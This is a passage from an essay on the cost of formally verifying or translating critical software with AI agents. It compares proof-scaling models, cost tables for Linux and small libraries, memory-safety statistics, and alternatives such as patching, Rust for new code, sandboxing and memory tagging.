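### Finding maintainers for machine-written code

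Somebody also has to take responsibility for the new code, and many maintainers are already struggling with contributions from AI. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain Linux's networking code, said of the 7.3 release, "We are completely overwhelmed, of course." He estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches intended for the next release looked like low-priority, AI-driven fixes and clean-ups. The maintainers use several AI models to help review patches, but he warned that the models "can only do so much".

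Linux's guidance on tool-assisted patches lets maintainers ask for extra testing, put the patches at the back of the queue or reject them (Constantin, 2026, *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*). Torvalds is fairly relaxed about AI-driven fixes, which he would rather receive at the start of a release than near its end, and he hopes they are becoming a normal part of development. But he says people often end up rewriting the patches AI tools suggest.

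These are mostly small changes to code that the maintainers know. A complete rewrite would give them a program they had never read, possibly in a language they don't use. A verified version would add specifications and proofs in yet another language. Agents could repair the proofs, but a maintainer who couldn't read the specifications wouldn't notice if an agent weakened one. A donor who pays for a proof would therefore also need to pay someone who understands it, perhaps for decades.

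### Certification and old devices

Makers of aircraft and industrial equipment often have to show that their software meets a safety standard. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industrial settings such as factories and power plants. Both require the manufacturer to link each safety requirement to the code and to evidence that the code meets it, and to analyse the effects of any later change. A Rust port replaces the code, so the manufacturer would have to produce much of the evidence again.

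A proof could supply part of that evidence. A supplement to DO-178C lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal methods, provided they can justify relying on the tools. But people would still have to argue that the specification itself makes the aircraft safe, and assessors would have to accept that argument.

Neither standard sets a price, and manufacturers rarely publish what they pay for certification. Hart gave a doubtful figure of $1,000 per line for the INTEGRITY operating system. At that rate, certifying xv6 would cost $6.7 million, about 32 times the AI cost of verifying it at Fable 5's list prices. Even if Hart's figure is ten times too high, certification would still cost about three times as much.

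Installation can cost a lot too. Some devices can't receive updates over a network, and some manufacturers no longer exist. Suppose a technician has to visit each of a utility's 10,000 controllers, and each visit takes half a day. At the pay rate used above, the visits would cost about $2.75 million, however long the new software was. If the controllers can't run the new software, the utility has to buy new ones.

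### Who pays, and who might refuse

Widely used open-source software has a free-rider problem. Suppose 1,000 companies use a library, and each would save $1,000 if somebody verified it. Spending $100,000 on verification would save them $1 million in total, but no single company would spend that much to save $1,000, and each can hope that another will pay. That leaves the work to the library's maintainers, who may be volunteers, even though the benefit would go to others.

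Cheaper proofs make this problem smaller. If verification cost $900, any one of the companies would gain by paying for it alone. Some companies benefit far more than others, so a large cloud provider might pay long before the price fell that low. But proofs need upkeep, which raises the same problem again every year. The seL4 team charges people who want particular features, but this solves the problem only for changes that somebody will pay for.

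*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that charities and other funders make one of two bets. The riskier one is to pay for research that greatly improves AI's ability to verify software, in the hope of handling programs of more than a million lines. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the result. Its candidates are:

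- the database SQLite (156,000 lines);
- KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines (150,000);
- libcurl, curl's data-transfer library (149,000);
- zlib (55,000);
- Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines (50,000).

The essay acknowledges that frequent changes to these programs would be a serious problem. The Great Refactor, the $100 million plan to translate open-source libraries into Rust, takes a different approach and includes grants for the libraries' maintainers.

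The essay also warns that operators of critical infrastructure may refuse new code even when somebody else has paid for it, because many have strict uptime requirements. It gives no figures for how often operators refuse, but refusing can make financial sense. An operator knows how to work around the faults of a program that has run for twenty years, while a replacement may have new ones, as Bun's 19 regressions show.

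Suppose a water company would lose $50,000 by shutting down a plant to install and test free replacement software. The new software would prevent an attack that would cost the company $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The company would save an average of $10,000 a year, so it would need five years to recover its costs, and it might reasonably spend the money on something else. But if the attack would also cost the company's customers $20 million, they would gain an average of $200,000 a year. A funder could change the company's decision by paying for the shutdown as well as the software.

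## The bill for all critical software under different assumptions

Calculating the total bill from a price per line also requires knowing how many lines there are and how the price changes as programs get bigger. Both are uncertain, but the effect of program size matters far more.

### How much critical code there is

Nobody keeps a register of critical software, so any total depends on what one chooses to include. Apart from the COBOL row and the November 2026 count for Linux, the sizes below come from *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

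| Software | Lines of code | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 41.6 million | Includes comments and blank lines |
| Chrome browser | About 50 million | A round figure |
| SQLite | 156,000 | Changes with every release |
| KVM | 150,000 | Already counted as part of Linux |
| libcurl | 149,000 | Changes with every release |
| zlib | 55,000 | Other programs contain their own copies |
| Firecracker | 50,000 | Changes with every release |
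| COBOL in use | Unknown | Owners keep it private |

Some of these numbers are too high as estimates of the work needed. Much of Linux consists of drivers, and any one machine needs only a few of them. But the list leaves out a great deal, including phone networks, industrial controllers and the private systems of banks.

COBOL is the largest gap in the data. Industry estimates run to hundreds of billions of lines, but nobody can check them because banks and governments don't publish their code.

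A working target of 100 million lines is about enough for Linux, Chrome and 75 libraries of the average size in the table. The Great Refactor uses the same target. It excludes COBOL, and each 100 billion lines of COBOL would add 1,000 times the target. Nobody has measured the cost of verifying any COBOL.

### How proof effort grows with size

The seL4 team wanted to predict the cost of a proof from facts a manager knows early in a project. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, brings together what the team learned about three relationships.

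Researchers counted the lines of C code and specification for each call that programs can make to the seL4 kernel. Calls with twice as much code had roughly twice as much specification. Function points, a standard way to size software from its requirements, did not predict the size of either.

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found a strong positive linear relationship between person-weeks of effort and lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4.

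**Proof length grows roughly with the square of the statement's size.** *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. A lemma whose statement was twice as large needed about four times as much proof.

The proof for a kernel could plausibly grow with the square of the kernel's size, because every operation must preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, the proof has to cover 100 combinations. If the kernel doubles in size and has 20 of each, there are 400.

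Together, the three relationships give a formula. For a program of n lines, with constants a, b and c:

- specification = a × n
- proof = b × (specification)² = b × a² × n²
- effort = c × proof = (c × b × a²) × n²

A finished project supplies the value of the bracket. If a program of L lines took P person-years, the bracket equals P/L², so the effort for a new program is

E = P × (n/L)²

If proof length grew only in proportion to the specification, the formula would be E = P × (n/L). For a program ten times the size of seL4, the earlier formula gives a hundred times the effort, while this one gives ten times. For a program thousands of times larger, the choice of formula affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

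### What the square was measured on

The evidence for the square relationship comes from comparing lemmas within a project, not whole programs. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) defines the size of a statement as the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those rely on. The size of a proof includes the proofs of all the earlier lemmas it uses from the same project, so a three-line proof that uses a lemma with an eleven-line proof counts as fourteen lines.

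The relationship was clear in most of the six projects but almost disappeared in one of the seL4 projects. Many lemmas there referred to the whole kernel specification even though they would have been true of any specification, so they had huge statements and tiny proofs. Matichuk corrected for this by ignoring definitions that a proof never used. That restored the relationship, but a manager can't make the correction in advance because it requires the finished proof.

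If the square also held between projects, the main theorems of the six should follow it. They don't:

| Project | Definitions in the main theorem, after correction | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| A SAT solver, which finds out whether a logical formula can be true | 57 | 21,788 |
| JinjaThreads, a model of a Java-like language | 453 | 39,821 |
| seL4: invariants of the abstract specification | 949 | 32,214 |
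| seL4: programs change only what they have authority over | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| seL4: programs don't leak information | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| seL4: the executable specification refines the abstract one | 1,746 | 67,856 |

The seL4 invariant theorem involves nearly 17 times as many definitions as the SAT solver theorem. By the square rule, its proof should be 277 times as long, but it is only about 1.5 times as long. The comparison is rough because each seL4 count leaves out lemmas borrowed from the other seL4 projects, but the missing lemmas could hardly explain so large a difference.

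In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public library of 215 Isabelle projects. Proof size closely tracked the square of statement size in only about 50 of them, most of which verified software. Even in those, the constant multiplying the square ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that statement size alone can't predict proof size.

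Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that their three studies measured slightly different things. For example, one counted lines of specification and another counted definitions. They describe a predictive model as an open question.

Staples and colleagues also measured how long people took to write proofs. When AI agents write them, proof length is a poor measure of the work involved, as the much shorter Lean version of the xv6 proof showed.

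Comparisons between whole systems cover too narrow a range of sizes to settle whether proof length grows with the square of code size. Heiser, writing as microkerneldude, plotted the two for three hand-verified systems, and a quadratic curve fitted reasonably well. But the systems had between 3,800 and 8,500 lines, and Linux has nearly 5,000 times as many lines as the largest. Heiser himself considers comparisons by code size meaningless.

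The tool that checks C-to-Rust translations provides one data point for agents. Its largest case, the image library, was 23 times as long as its average program and took 51 times as much time. This corresponds to effort growing as length to the power 1.25. If effort had grown with the square of length, the library would have taken about 550 times as much time. However, one library is very weak evidence about software in general.

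The quadratic relationship suggests that large, tightly connected programs could be disproportionately expensive to verify. Matichuk expects it to hold best for invariants of code that doesn't divide into modules. It hasn't been shown to predict the cost of verifying Linux.

### Linux in one piece or in many

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* works out the cost of verifying Linux from an optimistic starting point of 8 person-years for 10,000 lines, the seL4 team's estimate for repeating its work. Linux, at about 40 million lines, is 4,000 times as large. The two formulas give:

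- linear growth: 8 × 4,000 = 32,000 person-years
- quadratic growth: 8 × 4,000² = 128 million person-years

At the lower seL4 pay rate, the first would cost $4.4 billion and the second $18 trillion.

Dividing the program into modules moves the answer between these extremes. Heiser shows why. If k equal modules each have n/k lines, and people can verify each one separately, the total is

k × P × (n/(k × L))² = P × (n/L)² / k

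Ten modules would therefore cost a tenth as much as one large program. For Linux:

| Size of each module | Number of modules | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million lines | 1 | 128 million |
| 1 million lines | 40 | 3.2 million |
| 100,000 lines | 400 | 320,000 |
| 10,000 lines | 4,000 | 32,000 |

Heiser calls this calculation vastly oversimplified. Each module needs a specification of what it offers the others, so the modules' specifications are longer in total than a single specification of the whole system. If they were 50% longer, every figure below the first row would be 2.25 times as high. Someone also has to prove that the modules work together. Dividing the code into ever smaller modules eventually stops saving money, because every proof has some fixed cost. The smallest system in Heiser's comparison, with only 500 lines, needed more proof than a quadratic relationship would predict.

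Modules help only if their interfaces are narrow, so that one module's proof depends on very little about the others. The xv6 proof contains a good example. The kernel counts the references to each open file but never checks whether the counter has overflowed. This is safe only because the whole system can have a limited number of file descriptors open. A proof that examined every process each time a counter went up would be very long. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes a shorter one. At start-up, the proof gives each process a fixed number of imaginary tokens, and code must hold a token to increase a counter. The proof for a single function then mentions only its own token, but there are never enough tokens to overflow a counter.

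The interface between the kernel and ordinary programs is also narrow. The researchers could prove what `echo` and the shell do using the kernel's specifications, without revisiting its proofs.

Some code is harder to divide into modules that can be verified separately. Heiser doubts that modules would make seL4 much cheaper to verify, suggesting that a microkernel is what remains after the easy parts are removed. Linux's device drivers look separate, but a faulty driver written in C can write to memory anywhere in the kernel. Verifiers have to prove that a driver won't do this before they can assume that other modules' data is safe from it. Translating the driver into safe Rust first would let the compiler enforce much of this separation, so money spent on translation could make later proofs cheaper.

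### The million-line ceiling

The same essay, from the blog Strange Attractor, asks how large a program people could realistically verify with AI's help. It assumes quadratic growth from seL4's 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. It also sets a ceiling of 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort that had gone into writing Linux. If AI makes people s times as productive, the largest affordable program has

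n = 10,000 × √(7,500 × s / 20) lines

| AI speed-up | Largest program, by the formula | The essay's rounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 194,000 lines | 100,000 |
| 10 times | 612,000 lines | 500,000 |
| 100 times | 1.9 million lines | 1 million |

Because effort grows with the square of a program's size, making people a hundred times as productive lets them verify a program only ten times as large. To verify 100 million lines as one program within the ceiling, AI would have to make people about 270,000 times as productive. If effort grew linearly with size, 27 times would be enough.

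The essay gives 3 to 10 times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years. Mathematics benchmarks suggested about 100 times, but studies of programmers ranged from a 56% speed-up to a 19% slowdown. The xv6 project took roughly a thirty-seventh of the human effort of seL4, which already exceeds the forecast of 3 to 10 times, though AI doesn't explain all of the saving. The essay also expressed uncertainty about how much AI would help with programs that run on several cores at once. xv6 is such a program, and the agents did need people's help with that aspect of it.

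If we start from xv6's 0.56 person-years for 6,657 lines instead of from seL4, the same ceiling allows a program of about 770,000 lines. So if effort grows with the square of program size, the essay's million lines is still a fair estimate of the limit, and the limit has arrived sooner than the essay predicted. But people would no longer be the largest expense, at about $1 billion compared with $2.8 billion for the agents' tokens at Claude Fable 5's list prices.

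If the assumption of quadratic scaling with program size is wrong, there is no particular ceiling at a million lines. xv6 alone can't test that assumption, because it provides data at only one size.

### A hundred million lines at a constant price

The simplest estimate assumes that each line costs the same in a large program as it did in the project used to calculate the price per line. For proofs, this amounts to treating the 100 million lines as about 15,000 separate programs the size of xv6.

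| Work | Price per line | 100 million lines | People's time not in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by hand, as for seL4 | $400 | $40 billion | None |
| Proof by agents, as for xv6, at Fable 5's prices | $31 | $3.1 billion | Up to 8,400 person-years |
| The same at Fable 5.2's prices | $10 | $1 billion | Up to 8,400 person-years |
| Translation by hand, by an industry estimate | $1,000 | $100 billion | None |
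| Translation by agents, as for Bun | 31 cents | $31 million | Testing and repair before release |
| Translation as budgeted by the Great Refactor | 98 cents | $98 million | None |
| Proof that a translation matches, as for very small C programs | 22 cents | $22 million | Deciding which inputs are valid |

Proof by agents costs $4.3 billion at Fable 5's prices and the lower pay rate, or $5.2 billion at the higher one. That is about a tenth of the cost of proof by hand. It is also about 140 times the AI cost of translation, which helps explain why people who want quick results usually propose translation.

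These rows cover different work. The $31 million is the cost of producing new programs that pass their old tests, but not of preparing them for release. The $4.3 billion would pay for proofs about machine code, but only of the properties that the xv6 researchers chose.

Proving only that the code has no run-time errors might cost much less. The secunet project spent under four euro cents per line on AI for its new security software, which would come to less than €4 million for 100 million lines. At the project's rate of supervision, that much code would also need up to about 200 person-years of human work. But the AI agents wrote the project's code themselves, in a language designed for such proofs. Old C code would cost more, though nobody has measured how much.

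Finding out what each program should do is a further expense. The xv6 price includes the specifications for one kernel, and one of the researchers had helped write it. Two earlier projects suggest what it might cost for unfamiliar code:

- Reading AI-written specifications, at about $100 for a 456-line C program, would cost $22 million for 100 million lines.
- Preparing specifications as in the verified-library test, at one day for each 65-line program, would cost about $850 million.

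The second figure is nearly 40 times the first, and neither includes the cost of interviewing a bank's staff about undocumented rules.

The table also leaves out the cost of deployment. If a tenth of the code needed a safety certificate, at $100 per line, certification would cost $1 billion. That would add about a quarter to the bill for proofs and make translation more than 30 times as expensive. The $100 rate is a tenth of the doubtful industry figure for the INTEGRITY operating system.

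### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the $4.3 billion for proof by agents and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total for 100 million lines |
|---|---|
| None | $4.3 billion |
| Tokens at Fable 5.2's prices | $2.1 billion |
| Free tokens | $1.2 billion |
| Ten years of upkeep, at 7% of the original cost a year | $7.3 billion |
| Ten years of upkeep, at 17% a year | $11.6 billion |
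| Experts need ten times as long per line | $15 billion |
| Cost grows as n to the power 1.25 | $48 billion |
| Cost grows with the square, within modules of 100,000 lines | $65 billion |
| Cost grows with the square, across all the code as one program | $65 trillion |

The last row is an extreme case, since Linux and Chrome are separate programs, but it shows how much the bill depends on the growth rule. Even the mild growth seen in the translation checker would make proof by agents more expensive than proof by hand at seL4's constant price, though proof by hand would become more expensive too.

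**Token prices** have a limited effect on the total. At Fable 5.2's prices, more than half of the total already goes to paying people, so further price cuts save less and less.

**Experts** are expensive, and there have never been many of them. The job needs up to 8,400 person-years from people who can design a proof and notice when an agent has proved the wrong thing. By April 2015, only 158 people had contributed to the Isabelle library that Blanchette and colleagues studied, and five of them had written about a third of it. Other proof assistants have their own users, and the numbers have grown since then, but even 500 suitable people could need about 17 years to do the work.

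The code would keep growing during those years. Suppose Linux gained 455,000 lines in every nine-week release, as it did at the start of work on version 7.4, and a third of them needed no proof. Then about 150 of the 500 experts would be needed full-time to verify new Linux code. Version 7.4 was a record release, so the usual burden would be smaller, but a slow programme might never catch up with the new code.

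Agents could relieve this shortage by taking over more of the design. Cutting the experts' time tenfold would shorten the schedule more than any fall in token prices. The job would then need 840 person-years, which 500 people could finish in less than two years.

**Upkeep** costs little in any one year but continues for as long as people use the software. The 7% rate comes from the xv6 updates, most of which were small. The 17% rate assumes one change a year as disruptive as the seL4 change that altered under 5% of the code. Total upkeep exceeds the original cost after about 14 years at 7% and six years at 17%. Critical software often stays in use much longer. If a funder paid only for the first proof, the software's owners would still have to pay $300 million to $730 million a year.

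### A smaller list

Verifying small programs limits the extra cost if costs grow faster than expected. The five components in the first table with fewer than 200,000 lines each total 560,000 lines. The next table shows what it would cost to prove and translate them. The proof costs are based on xv6, at $139,000 per person-year and Fable 5's token prices, and the translation costs are based on Bun.

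| Component | Translation into Rust, AI cost only | Proof, if cost grows linearly | Proof, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Already in Rust | $2.2 million | $16 million |
| zlib | $17,000 | $2.4 million | $20 million |
| libcurl | $46,000 | $6.4 million | $144 million |
| KVM | $47,000 | $6.5 million | $146 million |
| SQLite | $48,000 | $6.7 million | $158 million |
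| **Total** | **$158,000** | **$24 million** | **$483 million** |

The two totals for proof differ by a factor of 20, compared with 15,000 for the full target. With $100 million, a funder could verify about 20 components of this average size if cost grew linearly with size. If cost grew with the square of size, the same money would pay for verifying Firecracker and zlib but none of the three larger components. Under either assumption, it would more than cover the AI cost of translating all five.

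How hard a component is to verify depends on more than its size. libcurl handles many separate protocols, including HTTP and FTP, each with its own published standard, so the proof might divide easily by protocol. KVM is part of the Linux kernel and shares its memory, so a proof of KVM alone would have to assume that the rest of the kernel works correctly. A complete specification of SQLite would have to describe a whole query language. SQLite's owner might settle for proving something narrower, such as that the database never loses a completed transaction in a power failure.

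zlib would be a good program to verify first, because its purpose is easy to state. Nobody has published what its Lean version cost, but verifying the original C, with the tokens and hours recorded, would show how costs grow. zlib is about eight times the size of xv6. At the same token prices, linear growth predicts an AI bill of about $1.7 million, and quadratic growth predicts about $14 million. A funder could learn which was closer before committing billions to larger programs.

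## Whether the money would prevent more harm spent another way

Verifying or rewriting a program is worth paying for if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs, and more than the owner could prevent by spending the same money on something else.

Suppose a hospital could spend $100,000 on rewriting its appointment system in Rust and avoid an average of $150,000 in damage from attacks. The rewrite would save more than it costs, but if better protection for staff logins would cost the same and avoid $400,000 in damage, the hospital should buy that first. The benefits can also overlap. If regular patching already removes nine-tenths of the risk to the appointment system, the rewrite can prevent only the remaining $15,000 in damage.

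*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* leaves open whether translating its five candidates for proof would do more good for the money.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Most arguments for rewriting start from the claim that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure comes from software makers and researchers who counted the vulnerabilities in particular C and C++ programs. Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* collects these counts, and Chromium's *Memory safety* explains the count for Chrome.

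| Code | Share that were memory errors | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | About 70% | 912 high or critical bugs since 2015 |
| Microsoft's products | About 70% | Vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue each year |
| Apple's iOS 12 | 66% | 173 of 261 vulnerabilities |
| Apple's macOS Mojave | 71% | 213 of 298 vulnerabilities |
| Firefox's page-styling code | 74% | 51 bugs that Rust would have ruled out |
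| Ubuntu's Linux kernel | 65% | Six months of security updates |

Gaynor limits the conclusion to programs with millions of lines in a memory-unsafe language, though people often repeat it as if it applied to all software. It doesn't apply even to every C program. Rust would probably have prevented only 17% of this year's vulnerabilities in curl, which is written in C.

The figure also counts bugs rather than the harm they do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) analyses 182 recent entries. Three of the ten leading causes are kinds of memory error, and they account for 32 entries, or 18%, by the counts in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026). Command injection, in which an attacker tricks a program into running operating-system commands, accounts for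 20, and missing login checks for 11. The true share of memory errors is probably higher than 18%, because rarer kinds fall outside the top ten and some entries are too vague to classify.

Google's estimate is much higher. It attributes 75% of the vulnerabilities in zero-day exploits to memory errors, according to ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach*. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. Such attacks often target phones and browsers, which contain a lot of C and C++, and that may explain much of the gap.

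### How much of the loss is avoidable

Many attackers don't need a software bug. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches. Of those that didn't begin with staff errors or misuse, 31% started with an exploited vulnerability, 16% with phishing and 13% with stolen or guessed credentials. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, according to a Verizon finding cited by Passwork, which sells a password manager.

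If 31% of breaches start with a vulnerability, and between 18% and 75% of those vulnerabilities are memory errors, then memory errors start between 5% and 23% of breaches. The estimate is crude because attackers use some vulnerabilities thousands of times and others once.

The financial losses suggest an even smaller role for memory errors. Victims reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, and fraud made up almost 85% of that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists $8.6 billion lost to investment scams and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. It lists $435 million for data breaches.

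About $3 billion of the total was not fraud. If memory errors caused 5% to 23% of it, they cost $160 million to $700 million a year. Suppose, generously, that 100 million lines of new code could prevent all of that loss:

- **Translation**, at the Great Refactor's $98 million, would pay for itself within a year even at the low figure.
- **Proof**, at $4.3 billion plus $300 million a year for upkeep, would take about 11 years to pay for itself at the high figure. At the low figure it never would.

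Reported losses are a poor measure of some kinds of harm, though. They leave out most espionage and any rare disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as a long blackout. For power grids and telephone networks, preventing such disasters may be the main reason to spend the money.

Memory safety wouldn't prevent all of those disasters either. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, yet its 2021 vulnerability let spies and ransomware gangs into systems around the world. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which was designed to bypass two-factor authentication. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to turn to other methods as memory errors become scarcer, which would reduce the savings from their plan.

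### The case for leaving old code alone

The strongest alternative to rewriting is to write new code in Rust and leave the old code in place. Google's Android team has shifted new development towards memory-safe languages since about 2019, and changes old C and C++ mostly to fix bugs.

Google (2024) defends this policy with an argument about age. People gradually find and fix the vulnerabilities in any piece of code. If a vulnerability survives for L years on average, and the chance of someone finding it stays constant, the fraction left after t years is

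e^(−t/L)

Google's simulation uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, about 14% (e^(−2)) of the original vulnerabilities remain, a 7.4-fold drop in vulnerabilities per line. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a 3.4-fold drop. Either way, most vulnerabilities are in recent code, so a team can remove most of the risk by no longer adding new vulnerabilities. Google, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, says the returns on rewrites "diminish over time as code gets older".

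Android's record supports this. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Their number also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024. Google partly credits its work on making the old code safer. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors' share of vulnerabilities dropped below 20% in 2025.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and had found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One bug is too little evidence for a precise rate, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the true Rust rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be only about a fiftieth of the C and C++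 rate.

Rust also seems to save Google money. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google has to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. A policy of writing new code in Rust can therefore cost little or nothing once programmers have learned the language, whereas rewriting existing code is always an extra expense.

If old libraries have 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities than the Great Refactor proposal implies, its claimed savings would also fall, from $2 billion to about $270 million. If curl's low share of memory errors is typical as well, they would fall to about $65 million, less than the project would cost.

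Google does rewrite some old code. Chromium's engineers have replaced the parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, and Google's security team did the same with giflib, the GIF library that InfoQ described. This code reads files from strangers, so an attacker can reach any remaining bug.

### What AI bug-finding changes

The lifetimes in Google's formula come only from vulnerabilities that people have found, so old code could appear to have few vulnerabilities partly because the people searching it had run out of ideas for finding more.

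AI tools are now finding many of these bugs. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Curl, which dates from the 1990s, had 81 confirmed vulnerabilities this year. *24 Sicherheitslücken in Android* (2026) reports 24 Android vulnerabilities found with an AI agent from GitHub. These totals don't show how old the faulty code was, but they make it harder to believe that mature programs are nearly free of vulnerabilities.

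That weakens the case for ignoring old code, but it isn't necessarily an argument for rewriting it, because an owner who runs the same tools first can fix the old code's bugs much faster than before.

The owner also has to install the fixes. If a water company never updates a controller, the controller keeps all its vulnerabilities, however many the manufacturer repairs in the latest version. AI makes that device more dangerous, because attackers can use it to work out from each published repair what is wrong with the old version.

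### Can patching keep up?

Galois argues that spending the money another way would not prevent more harm. Defenders have to find every exploitable bug, while an attacker needs only one, and AI is making attacks cheaper. Proving critical components correct would remove whole classes of vulnerability before release, so Galois calls verification "the last patch you need". Galois sells verification work, and the phrase leaves out the cost of keeping proofs valid as the code changes.

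Some of the evidence supports Galois. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reports that the first exploit now comes, on average, seven days before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of that average, but no patching team can protect its customers from those. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

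So far, though, attackers haven't gained much from the many newly found bugs. In research covering the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck found that flaws discovered with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, which covers the same research, quotes an analyst who thinks AI is more likely to help defenders for now. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make software harder to attack eventually, but warns of a dangerous period before then.

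Patching is also faster than verification. Mozilla fixed its 423 bugs in a month, while verifying the much smaller xv6 took 102 days. At the $3,000 per repair that Bradley and Sastry assume, Mozilla's fixes would have cost about $1.3 million, and they could reach users in ordinary updates.

Suppose programmers add 100 vulnerabilities to a product each year, and the team finds and fixes half of all those present. The total settles at 200, where the team fixes as many each year as programmers add. If AI helps the team fix 90% a year, the total settles at about 111. If the team also writes new code in Rust and adds only ten vulnerabilities a year, it settles at about 11. Combining patching with Rust therefore greatly reduces the number of vulnerabilities but doesn't eliminate them, and Galois is right that one may be enough for an attacker.

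### Containing bugs instead of removing them

Owners can also limit what an attacker gains from a bug that nobody has found. A sandbox runs risky code in a separate process with few privileges, which helps against logic errors as well as memory errors. Chrome relies on this heavily, but Chromium's engineers say they are reaching its limits. Each extra process uses memory, and on Android more processes make the phone close background apps far more often. Chrome's network code, a large C++ component, reads data from anyone on the internet, but giving every website its own copy would multiply the processes.

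Other defences make particular memory errors harder to exploit. Google's MiraclePtr protects parts of Chrome's C++ code against use-after-free bugs, where a program uses memory it has already freed. These bugs make up half of Chrome's serious memory errors. MiraclePtr works well enough that Google (2024) lowered the severity rating of the bugs it covers by one level. In Android, a hardened memory allocator called Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with areas the program cannot access. Scudo made the one Rust vulnerability mentioned above impossible to exploit.

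Hardware can do similar checks. With Arm's memory tagging, each 16-byte block of memory has one of 16 tags, and a pointer can access only blocks whose tag matches its own. In the `copy_name` example, the array `out` fills exactly one block, so the seventeenth byte of an overlong name lands in the next one. If the tags differ, the processor stops the program. Two random tags match one time in 16, so an attack occasionally succeeds. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, stores the permitted address range in every pointer, so it would always stop the seventeenth byte.

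Both designs turn an attack into a crash, as Rust does, and neither needs a specification or a rewrite. But both need processors that support them, and CHERI also requires owners to recompile their software and sometimes edit it. They are therefore attractive for the next generation of phones or controllers, but useless for most devices already in service.

| Measure | Main cost | What it covers | Time to take effect |
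|---|---|---|---|
| AI bug-finding and patching | About $3,000 per repair, every year | Any kind of bug, if somebody finds it | Weeks, where devices accept updates |
| Rust for new code | Training, then possibly a saving | Memory errors in new code | Android took six years to go from 76% to under 20% |
| Sandboxing | Memory and speed on every device | Damage from any bug inside the sandbox | Months or more to divide up an old program |
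| Memory tagging | New processors, some memory and speed | Most exploitable memory errors | When owners replace their devices |
| CHERI | New processors, recompiled and adapted software | Nearly all out-of-bounds access | Longer than tagging |
| Translation into Rust | 31 cents to $1 per line | Memory errors in old code | Months: Bun's release came 14 weeks after the merge |
| Proof | About $43 per line, including experts | Whatever the specification rules out | 102 days for xv6 |

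Some of the best alternatives don't involve code. Verizon found that organisations took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in cloud systems run by outside suppliers. An owner with such problems should probably fix them before paying for any proof.

### Where proof is still worth buying

A component of 50,000 lines, the size of Amazon's Firecracker, would contain 50 vulnerabilities at a rate of one per thousand lines. If AI tools found 45 of them and the owner fixed those for $135,000, a proof could then prevent harm only from the remaining five.

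If attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and each exploited one does $4.8 million of damage, as Bradley and Sastry assume, the five vulnerabilities represent an expected loss of $120,000. The proof would cost about $3.7 million over ten years, including upkeep at 7% a year. It would break even only if each exploited vulnerability did about $150 million of damage. If proof costs grow with the square of program size, that threshold rises to more than $1 billion. Heartbleed, which did $500 million or more of damage, falls between the two thresholds.

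For ordinary software, then, patching prevents more harm for the money. Proof can prevent more when a component's flaws would be catastrophic and so many systems share it that a single flaw exposes them all. The component also needs to be small, because costs may grow faster than its length, and stable, because at the higher upkeep rate of 17% a year the same proof would cost $5.9 million over ten years instead of $3.7 million.

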